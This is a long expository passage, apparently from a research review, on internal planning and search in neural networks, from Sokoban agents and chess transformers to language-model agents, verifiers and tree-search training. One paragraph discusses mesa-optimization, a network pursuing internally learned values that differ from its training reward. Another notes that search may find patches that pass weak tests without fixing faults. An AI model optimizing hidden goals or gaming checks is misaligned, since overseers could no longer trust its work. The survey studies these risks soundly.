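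The difference is partly one of degree, because a detector for "checkmate after this capture" already looks two plies ahead in one kind of position. The piece heads follow the rules of movement and some heads work at several distances, which supports a more general method, but the differences between types of puzzle are evidence against it.

Unfamiliar positions would be a useful further test, and Cruz proposes chess with slightly different rules. Mészáros and colleagues tested a different chess transformer and found that it chose weaker moves when they shuffled the starting pieces. This result doesn't distinguish between a network whose lookahead depends on familiar patterns and one that never looks ahead, since both would choose weaker moves.

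### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

The evidence is more complete for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a family of agents called DRC, for "deep repeating ConvLSTM". These agents learn from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or using a search procedure. A DRC network is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps activations from one step to the next. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, so it performs nine layer computations in sequence.

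If the agent has something like a search inside it, more computation before the first move should help. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that showing the network the first screen ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that the agent often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its internal plan changes faster during these pauses.

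Extra computation could improve a network's play without any planning, so researchers also looked for the plan itself. Bush and colleagues (2025) trained probes for concepts such as the direction in which a box will leave a square. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, these probes revealed a plan that affects the agent's actions. The plan developed in a way that resembled *bidirectional search*, which builds paths from both the start and the goal until they meet.

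### Reading the plan directly

Taufeeque and colleagues then found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a map with one activation per square of the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled 59 of the 96 channels *path channels*. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high activation on a square means a box there will later move right. Some channels represent roughly the next 10 moves, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network can therefore store two pushes that start from the same square but happen at different times and in different directions.

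To test the labels, the researchers set a channel's stored activations to zero before each move, so the network had to recompute them from the latest screen. The table shows the effect on the solve rate.

| Channels without stored activations | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 random path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

They also edited the activations to make the agent take a different action. Edits succeeded 86.3% of the time on the channels for box movements and 53.2% on those for the agent's own movements, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the earlier probes. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't cause the actions. This confirms the objection to probes in one case, although the plan the probes had found was real.

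### How the network builds a path

Because a path channel has a known meaning, the weights between path channels show how one part of a plan leads to the next. These weights form small grids called *kernels*, which the network applies at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues describe four processes:

1. **Start.** The network activates the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
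2. **Extend.** *Plan-extension kernels* continue each path by one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. Weaker kernels allow turns, so a path usually goes straight until something blocks it.
3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it.
4. **Choose.** If several directions compete for the same square, the strongest suppresses the others.

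Suppose a box must move eight squares to the right along an open row. The network first marks the first and last pushes. Every extension then adds one square at each end, so three extensions complete the path. If the network started only from the box, it would need seven extensions.

In one test level, the path that the network was building backward from the target reached a fork. One branch continued straight ahead, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative activation from the second wall spread back to the fork and weakened that branch, and the other branch grew until it joined the path from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the second wall to be positive, the network built its path through that wall.

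They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had faded next to a negative activation. When they made the negative activation positive, the neighbouring part of the plan didn't fade in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They suggest the second figure is lower because negative activations in the short-term channels have other uses, such as choosing between directions.

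### How far this is a search

The network has counterparts to the main parts of a search. Its kernels encode where a push takes a box, so they form part of a model. The network also extends several paths, abandons blocked ones and chooses among the rest. All of this developed without instructions to plan. Four other networks with the same design, trained separately, had similar path channels and kernels.

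The way the network evaluates paths is the least conventional part of its planning. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to a value function, because information about whether a path is good or bad spreads along it, much as a backup carries values. But the activations don't reflect a path's length, even though the agent loses 0.1 points with each step. The network usually finds the shortest path, but only because short paths connect first.

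To show this, the researchers gave the network two unfinished paths, one 13 steps long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. It chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares missing and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter one.

The Sokoban network also differs from a tree search, which keeps future positions separate and scores each one. Its competing paths share the same maps, so the process is closer to finding a route than to minimax or MCTS. The network trained on 10-by-10 levels, and in larger ones its activations fade before a long path is complete. It failed zigzag levels wider than 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to a width of 25, but larger factors can make the activations chaotic.

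The description is also incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also could not explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

Both research groups mention *learned optimization*, or mesa-optimization, in which a trained network pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Jenner and colleagues note that it could create new risks and that networks like Leela might be useful for studying them. Taufeeque and colleagues present the Sokoban agent as an existing example. They argue that the agent's internal values leave out the penalty for each step that is part of its training reward, but they call this difference benign. Their claim depends on accepting the path activations as a value function, which is the weakest part of the comparison with search.

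### Blocks and future steps in language models

Language models can plan in writing, but they might also choose later words before writing them. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for such unwritten plans in two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used Blocksworld, a task in which a planner moves coloured blocks between piles to reach a given arrangement. After extra training, the models filled in the missing colour at each step of a plan. On the hardest puzzles, with six blocks and six steps, they completed 61% and 63% of plans correctly.

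The researchers trained probes on 400 puzzles that the models had solved. At the first step, a probe on Llama 2 predicted the colour for the sixth step with 51% accuracy, and accuracy was higher for nearer steps.

Random guessing among six colours, which would be right about 17% of the time, is too low a baseline because the prompt contains the goal, which shows which blocks end up on top of which. A probe could beat chance by using information about the goal in the activations. The test set had only 80 puzzles, so the measured accuracy is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

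A second experiment hid the colours in all earlier steps from the model's attention, then revealed those in one step. Revealing the second step raised Vicuna's probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. Men and colleagues argue that a model that planned only one step at a time would not benefit. But the second step also records where a block went, and even a one-step planner needs to know where the blocks are. The experiment therefore shows that the models use earlier steps, but not that they planned ahead.

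### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known evidence for planning in a language model comes from a 2025 study at Anthropic, in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) describe the result in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. The first line says that a man "saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey's team suppressed the activations for "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

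This is stronger evidence than a probe alone would give, because changing the planned word changed the text that led up to it. The model had at least two candidate words available, but it needed only to represent a planned word and write toward it, without generating and scoring several complete lines.

Nainani and colleagues turned this kind of evidence into a general test. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it meets two conditions:

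- It promotes that token, which must be among the ten or so that the feature makes most likely.
- Suppressing it early on changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the text.

If suppressing the feature matters only just before the later token appears, the model is improvising.

They applied the test to Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. Given the same first line, it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so by this test the model improvised its rhyme, and a good rhyme alone is not evidence of a plan.

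The researchers also tested 60 short programming tasks that the model solved. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not assign either label to the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. It wrote a comma after the list's name and, eight tokens later, the "1" that selects this element. When the researchers suppressed features for "1" before the comma, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma, and the program failed its test.

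The same example shows a weakness of the test. Once the bracket is closed, there is no place left for the "1", so the later token disappears whatever the feature represents. The feature might represent a plan to write "1" or, more generally, that the sort needs another instruction. Nainani and colleagues also found features that met both conditions but mostly promoted tokens unrelated to the task. They excluded cases where suppression produced nonsense or where the later token was already in the prompt.

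Some further evidence comes from the same model before instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. This earlier version solved all 11 tasks in which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which the tuned model planned. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid, the earlier version had features for two competing continuations, "2" and a minus sign. It continued with the minus sign and wrote a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula.

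Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves plans the model could already form. The conclusion is tentative because it rests on only 13 tasks, and those tasks may simply have been harder. The three language-model studies used models released in 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about how much current models plan internally.

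## Language-model agents and open-ended actions

A language model that chooses its rhyme early is planning one line ahead. An agent built on such a model may have to plan dozens of actions, such as searching a shop's website, editing files or sending an email. This is harder than planning a chess move for several reasons. The actions are texts, and there are too many possible texts to list. The agent cannot try out some actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, because it cannot undo them. It also has no fixed rules for predicting what a website will show after a click or for judging whether a half-finished report is good.

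### Proposing, simulating and scoring

Most search methods for language-model agents follow a pattern that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls propose–simulate–score. A language model proposes k candidate actions. A simulator, a learned world model or the real environment supplies the result of each action, and a scorer ranks the results.

Suppose an agent has to buy the cheapest blue kettle in an online shop, and k is 3. The scores in the table are made up.

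| Proposed action | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Show only blue kettles | A list of blue kettles in no particular order | 0.7 |
| Sort by price | A list that starts with the cheapest kettles of any colour | 0.6 |
| Buy the first kettle | An order for a kettle that may be neither blue nor cheap | 0.1 |

The agent takes the first action, reads the page that really appears, and starts again. In a deeper search, the model would also propose actions from each predicted page.

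The language model's proposed actions replace the list of legal moves, so the search is a form of heuristic pruning. The agent can't choose an action that the model never proposes, and several proposals may be the same action in different words.

Each step of the search also takes far longer than in chess. With five proposals per state and a depth of three, the tree has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 predicted states. Predicting and scoring each state takes two calls to a language model, and generating the proposals takes another 31 calls. If the calls run one after another at two seconds each, the agent would need more than 11 minutes to choose one action.

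The designer also decides how much text counts as one action. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes searches in which each branch adds one reasoning step, and others in which each node is a complete solution and each branch rewrites it. Small steps let the scorer intervene earlier but make the tree larger.

### Two early tree searches

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of search to the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed the next operation, judged whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, and kept the five most promising partial solutions at each step. It solved 74% of 100 hard puzzles, compared with 4% when it wrote out a single line of reasoning. The search had an advantage in this comparison because it used far more computation. Without the search, GPT-4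 solved 49% when it had 100 separate attempts per puzzle and any correct attempt counted.

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), Koh, McAleer and colleagues had an agent explore up to 20 web pages before committing to a course of action. A language model scored each page from its screenshot. With GPT-4o, search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, whose tasks also require looking at images. To return to an earlier page, the program reset the website and repeated the actions that had led there. The program can reset a test copy this way, but it can't undo a purchase on a live shop that has already charged the customer.

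### Step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) that language-model agents need search because step-by-step reasoning amounts to a *greedy policy*. At each step, the agent takes whichever action looks best, without evaluating where it leads.

The first proof uses two actions. One has the higher score but leads to no reward, and the other leads to a reward one step later. A greedy agent takes the higher-scoring action and gets nothing, however large the missed reward is.

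Considering more options doesn't necessarily help. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial plans, ranked by the total score of their steps so far. If it keeps eight, and nine dead ends score higher at first than the good action, it drops the good action before reaching its reward. An agent that looks one step further finds the reward and chooses correctly.

Lookahead can fail in the same way if the rewards lie further off. If each reward arrives just after a k-step lookahead ends, then in a task of H steps the agent can miss

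⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

rewards, where the brackets round down. With H = 21 and k = 3, it misses five.

These proofs concern bad scores more than step-by-step choice, because a greedy agent with exact long-term values would act optimally. The proofs allow scores unrelated to future reward, so we need experiments to establish how shortsighted a language model's judgement is.

### How FLARE searches

Wang and colleagues' own planner is FLARE ("future-aware lookahead with reward estimation"). They tested it mainly on questions that an agent answers by moving through a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts in which links such as "directed by" connect people, places and works. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, the agent follows one link from the film to the director and another to the birthplace. Each question came with a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the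 answer.

Before each real step, FLARE runs a small Monte Carlo tree search:

1. **Propose.** A language model selects at most eight candidate actions in each state that the search expands.
2. **Simulate.** The search runs 16 simulations, each up to three steps deep. It chooses among known branches by a rule close to UCT.
3. **Score.** A language model compares several simulated paths and scores each path as a whole. If a new path closely resembles one of up to 200 stored paths, FLARE reuses the stored score.
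4. **Back up.** Each action's value is the average score of the paths that include it. FLARE takes the first action with the highest value, observes the new state and searches again.

Eight candidates at each of three steps make 512 paths, and 16 simulations average only two per first action. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the proposals and the scorer.

In a test of the proposal step, the full method answered 74.9% of questions correctly and used about 21,000 tokens. Without pruning, accuracy fell to 69.5% at the default number of simulations. A larger search without pruning reached 75.4% but used 61,000 tokens. Removing the stored scores hardly changed accuracy but increased token use to 34,000.

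### What FLARE achieved

Wang and colleagues compared FLARE with three simpler planners. The single-step planner takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps eight partial paths. The lookahead planner follows each candidate for two steps and adds up the scores. The table shows the share of correct answers on three sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two *harnesses*, the software that turns a model into an agent by running its actions, storing information and handling errors.

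| Planner | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% |

Search also made up for a smaller model. With FLARE, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 beat GPT-4o using single-step choice in five of six comparisons and came within 0.1 points in the sixth. As the token budget grew, FLARE kept improving after beam search and lookahead levelled off.

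The tasks are short, however, for a study of long-horizon planning. WebQSP questions usually require following one or two links and CWQ questions two to four, so a three-step search can often reach the answer itself. The agent can also look up in the graph exactly which links are available and where each one leads, but few websites or offices provide either kind of information.

### World models made of text

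Where no simulator exists, an agent can use a *text world model*, which takes a state and an action and describes what follows. The program WebDreamer, for instance, prompts GPT-4o to describe the page that each possible click would open. Some world models describe only the changes, because a typical click alters a small part of a page that may be thousands of tokens long.

Li and colleagues report that models trained on simple text environments such as ALFWorld, a simulated household, predict one step ahead with about 99% accuracy. But small errors accumulate over a rollout, as they do in MuZero's learned model.

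The survey's figures for models that rely on prompting are consistent with this. These models identify the correct next state more than 75% of the time, but the share of their plans that match a complete procedure rarely exceeds 65%. These are different tests, so the gap is only a rough measure of drift. One system's world model looks up tutorials before it predicts. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, its rollouts were useful for up to three steps and less useful after that.

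A prediction can also be nearly word-perfect and still mislead the agent. If a predicted shop page reproduces the layout and prices but omits the product the agent is looking for, the agent will choose the wrong action. A rougher description that includes the product would be more useful. For this reason, some researchers now reward world models for predictions that lead an agent to the same decision as the real page would, rather than for similar wording.

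Another remedy is to have the language model write the world model as a program. One group had a model translate the rules of games into Python, then ran Monte Carlo tree search on the code. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games they tested. Code doesn't drift, but it can contain mistakes, and it suits only environments whose rules someone can state. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes a compromise called WALL-E, which learns explicit rules from experience and uses them to correct the language model's predictions.

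A world model that is reliable for only one step can still check an action before the agent takes it. In the kettle example, it could predict that "Buy" will place an order immediately, and the agent could reject the action. A system called WAC predicts the result of each candidate action, and a second model rates its confidence in that action. If every rating is too low, the agent receives the reasons and proposes new actions. Such checks are most valuable before steps the agent cannot reverse.

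### When the scorer is wrong

The ranking depends on a *verifier*, which may be a program that tests an answer or a learned model that scores it. Some verifiers evaluate only complete answers, while others also evaluate intermediate steps. Wei and colleagues find that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding. They cite gains of 10–40% over greedy text generation in these fields.

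An imperfect verifier limits what additional search can achieve. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct and the verifier scores each of them 0.8. Most wrong answers score less, but one answer in a hundred is a convincing mistake that scores 0.9. The agent draws n answers and submits the one with the highest score. It succeeds if the sample contains a correct answer and no convincing mistake, which has probability

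0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ

| Answers drawn | Success with this verifier | Success with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 64% | 67% |
| 15 | 83% | 96% |
| 50 | 61% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 37% | nearly 100% |

Drawing more answers mainly helps the agent find a correct one until it has about 15, after which it mainly turns up wrong answers that look convincing. This is the same overestimation bias that arises when a search compares leaf positions, except that the agent is comparing texts.

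*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) found the same reversal in experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of mathematics problems, using verifiers of both types. Verifier-guided search did better than repeated sampling when there were few samples, but its advantage shrank as the number of samples grew, and eventually it did worse. The verifiers sometimes ranked wrong steps above right ones and pruned every path that led to a correct answer.

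The FLARE experiments measured how a misleading score affected single decisions. The researchers looked for *myopic traps*, first steps that scored near the top but put the answer out of reach or much further away. They included only questions in which another first step still led to the answer. The table shows how often each planner chose a trap, when it made its first error on average, and how often it still found the answer afterwards.

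| Planner | Chose a trap first | First error | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | step 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | step 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | step 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | step 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step planner did. This looks like overestimation bias again, since beam search compares more paths by the same misleading score. Its overall accuracy was still higher, perhaps because it recovered more often. The planners performed about equally well when they all had to start with a correct step, and they all failed when they had to start with a trap. Most of FLARE's advantage therefore came from the first decision.

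Even a program that runs tests can be an imperfect verifier. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data. A search that tries many patches against weak tests has more chances to find one that passes without fixing the fault.

### Search written out in the model's reasoning

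A language model can also search without a separate program. It writes down a possible step, follows it for a few lines, and tries a different step if it finds a problem. The whole search is then one text that people can read, unlike a plan that exists only in a network's activations.

Search written out in a reasoning model's answer can take less compute than search run by an external program. An external program that simulates five candidates for three steps needs 15 calls to its world model, but a reasoning model can simulate them all in one long answer. It can also use what it learned on an abandoned path when it explores the next one. An external program keeps the branches separate, can run them in parallel, and can test them in a real environment. It also guarantees that the agent considers alternatives, whereas a reasoning model may settle on the first option it generates.

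DeepMind's *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches with language models trained on chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. For external search, the model supplied the moves, resulting positions and values for a Monte Carlo tree search, without a game engine. For internal search, the model learned to write out a search tree as text before choosing its move. Both methods made the model play substantially better. With external search, it reached grandmaster level in chess, and the number of positions it examined per move was closer to a human's than to a chess engine's. Board games have exact rules that a model can learn almost perfectly, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model would simulate an office or a website.

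An external search can also be used to teach a model to search within its written reasoning. Dyna-Mind (Li and colleagues) builds search trees in a real environment and turns them into reasoning texts in which several actions are simulated and compared before one is chosen. After training on these texts, the model carries out its plans and learns from the actual results. It completed more tasks when its simulations were more accurate.

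The FLARE paper compares the two approaches in ALFWorld, an interactive environment where the agent reads descriptions of a house and completes chores by typing commands. ReAct is a simple harness in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. Reflexion adds written criticism of earlier attempts.

| Harness or method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.3% |
| Reflexion | 64.2% |
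| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with tree search, following the whole plan | 73.5% |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning, with written reasoning | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

The trained policy, which reasons in writing but has no external search, did practically as well as FLARE. Their 0.4-point difference amounts to less than one task out of 200. This weakens the claim that coherent planning requires an explicit search at decision time, although the trained policy had already learned from experience and the ReAct agents had not. The comparison also measures only success rate, so it doesn't show which method would do better with equal computation.

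FLARE scores about 4 points higher than the tree search that follows its whole plan, a difference that is also within the range of chance for 200 tasks. Replanning after every step may not always be worth the extra computation. Chen and colleagues cite a study of agents that call tools to work with data, in which planning the whole task at the start and replanning only when necessary was as accurate as reasoning before every action and used a third to a half of the tokens.

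### Tree search during training

A model can also learn from examples produced by search, as AlphaZero does, and then answer without searching. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search for its reasoning model R1 and reported in January 2025 that it had not worked well, because there were too many possible texts and a reliable value model was hard to train. R1 learned instead from complete attempts at problems with checkable answers.

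Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, made tree search useful in this type of training. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with little further progress in sight. They selected mathematics problems that the model failed on all four attempts. For each problem, the model wrote several possible next steps, then several continuations of those, until some paths reached an answer that a program could check.

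A correct final answer counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1. The search passes this result back along the path and gives more weight to later steps. In a ten-step correct solution, the fifth step receives 0.5 and the final step 1. A later failure doesn't lower the value of a step that has already led to a correct answer, because a sound step can have bad continuations. Training then makes steps with above-average values more likely and the others less likely.

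If none of the new answers is correct, the method trains on the mistake in which the model was most confident. This gave an average score of 62.95%, compared with 62.09% for a wrong solution chosen at random. The search chooses where to continue by comparing all unfinished paths in the tree at once, which reduced the work per tree by about 10% compared with ordinary UCT on very hard problems. Each tree still took around 18 minutes, so the method stores the correct solutions it finds and reuses them.

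The researchers compared DeepSearch with further training of the same model by ordinary sampling. The table shows the models' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, which they answered without tree search.

| Further training | GPU hours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| Sampling, 325 steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| Sampling, 785 steps | 789 | 62.08% |
| Sampling, 1,875 steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
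| DeepSearch, 50 steps | 330 | 62.95% |

DeepSearch gained 1.25 points and sampling gained 0.08 with almost the same computation. This is a fair comparison of two ways to continue training, but it covers one small model and one subject. Wu and colleagues also claim a 72-fold gain in efficiency over the original model's training, which took 24,000 GPU hours. That figure is misleading because DeepSearch started from the finished model, so it depends on those hours too.

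The improvement depended on the details of the search. A basic version scored 60.27%, lower than the starting model. Better rules for assigning credit to individual steps raised the score to 62.32%, and the new way of choosing where to continue added the rest of the gain.

### Current agents and their harnesses

The FLARE experiments on ALFWorld used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so they compare planning methods and do not show what current agents can do. The research organisation METR measures current agents by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. By May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest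 that METR's current tasks can measure reliably.

Such a figure applies to a model and its harness together. Chen and colleagues report that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness, and they consider it unresolved how much each contributes. They also caution that benchmark results may not carry over to messier real work.

Better models, training or harnesses could also explain the growth in task length, so it is not direct evidence for tree search. An agent given a planning tool may not use it. Li and colleagues cite tests in which some agents could consult a world model before acting but did so in fewer than 1% of episodes.
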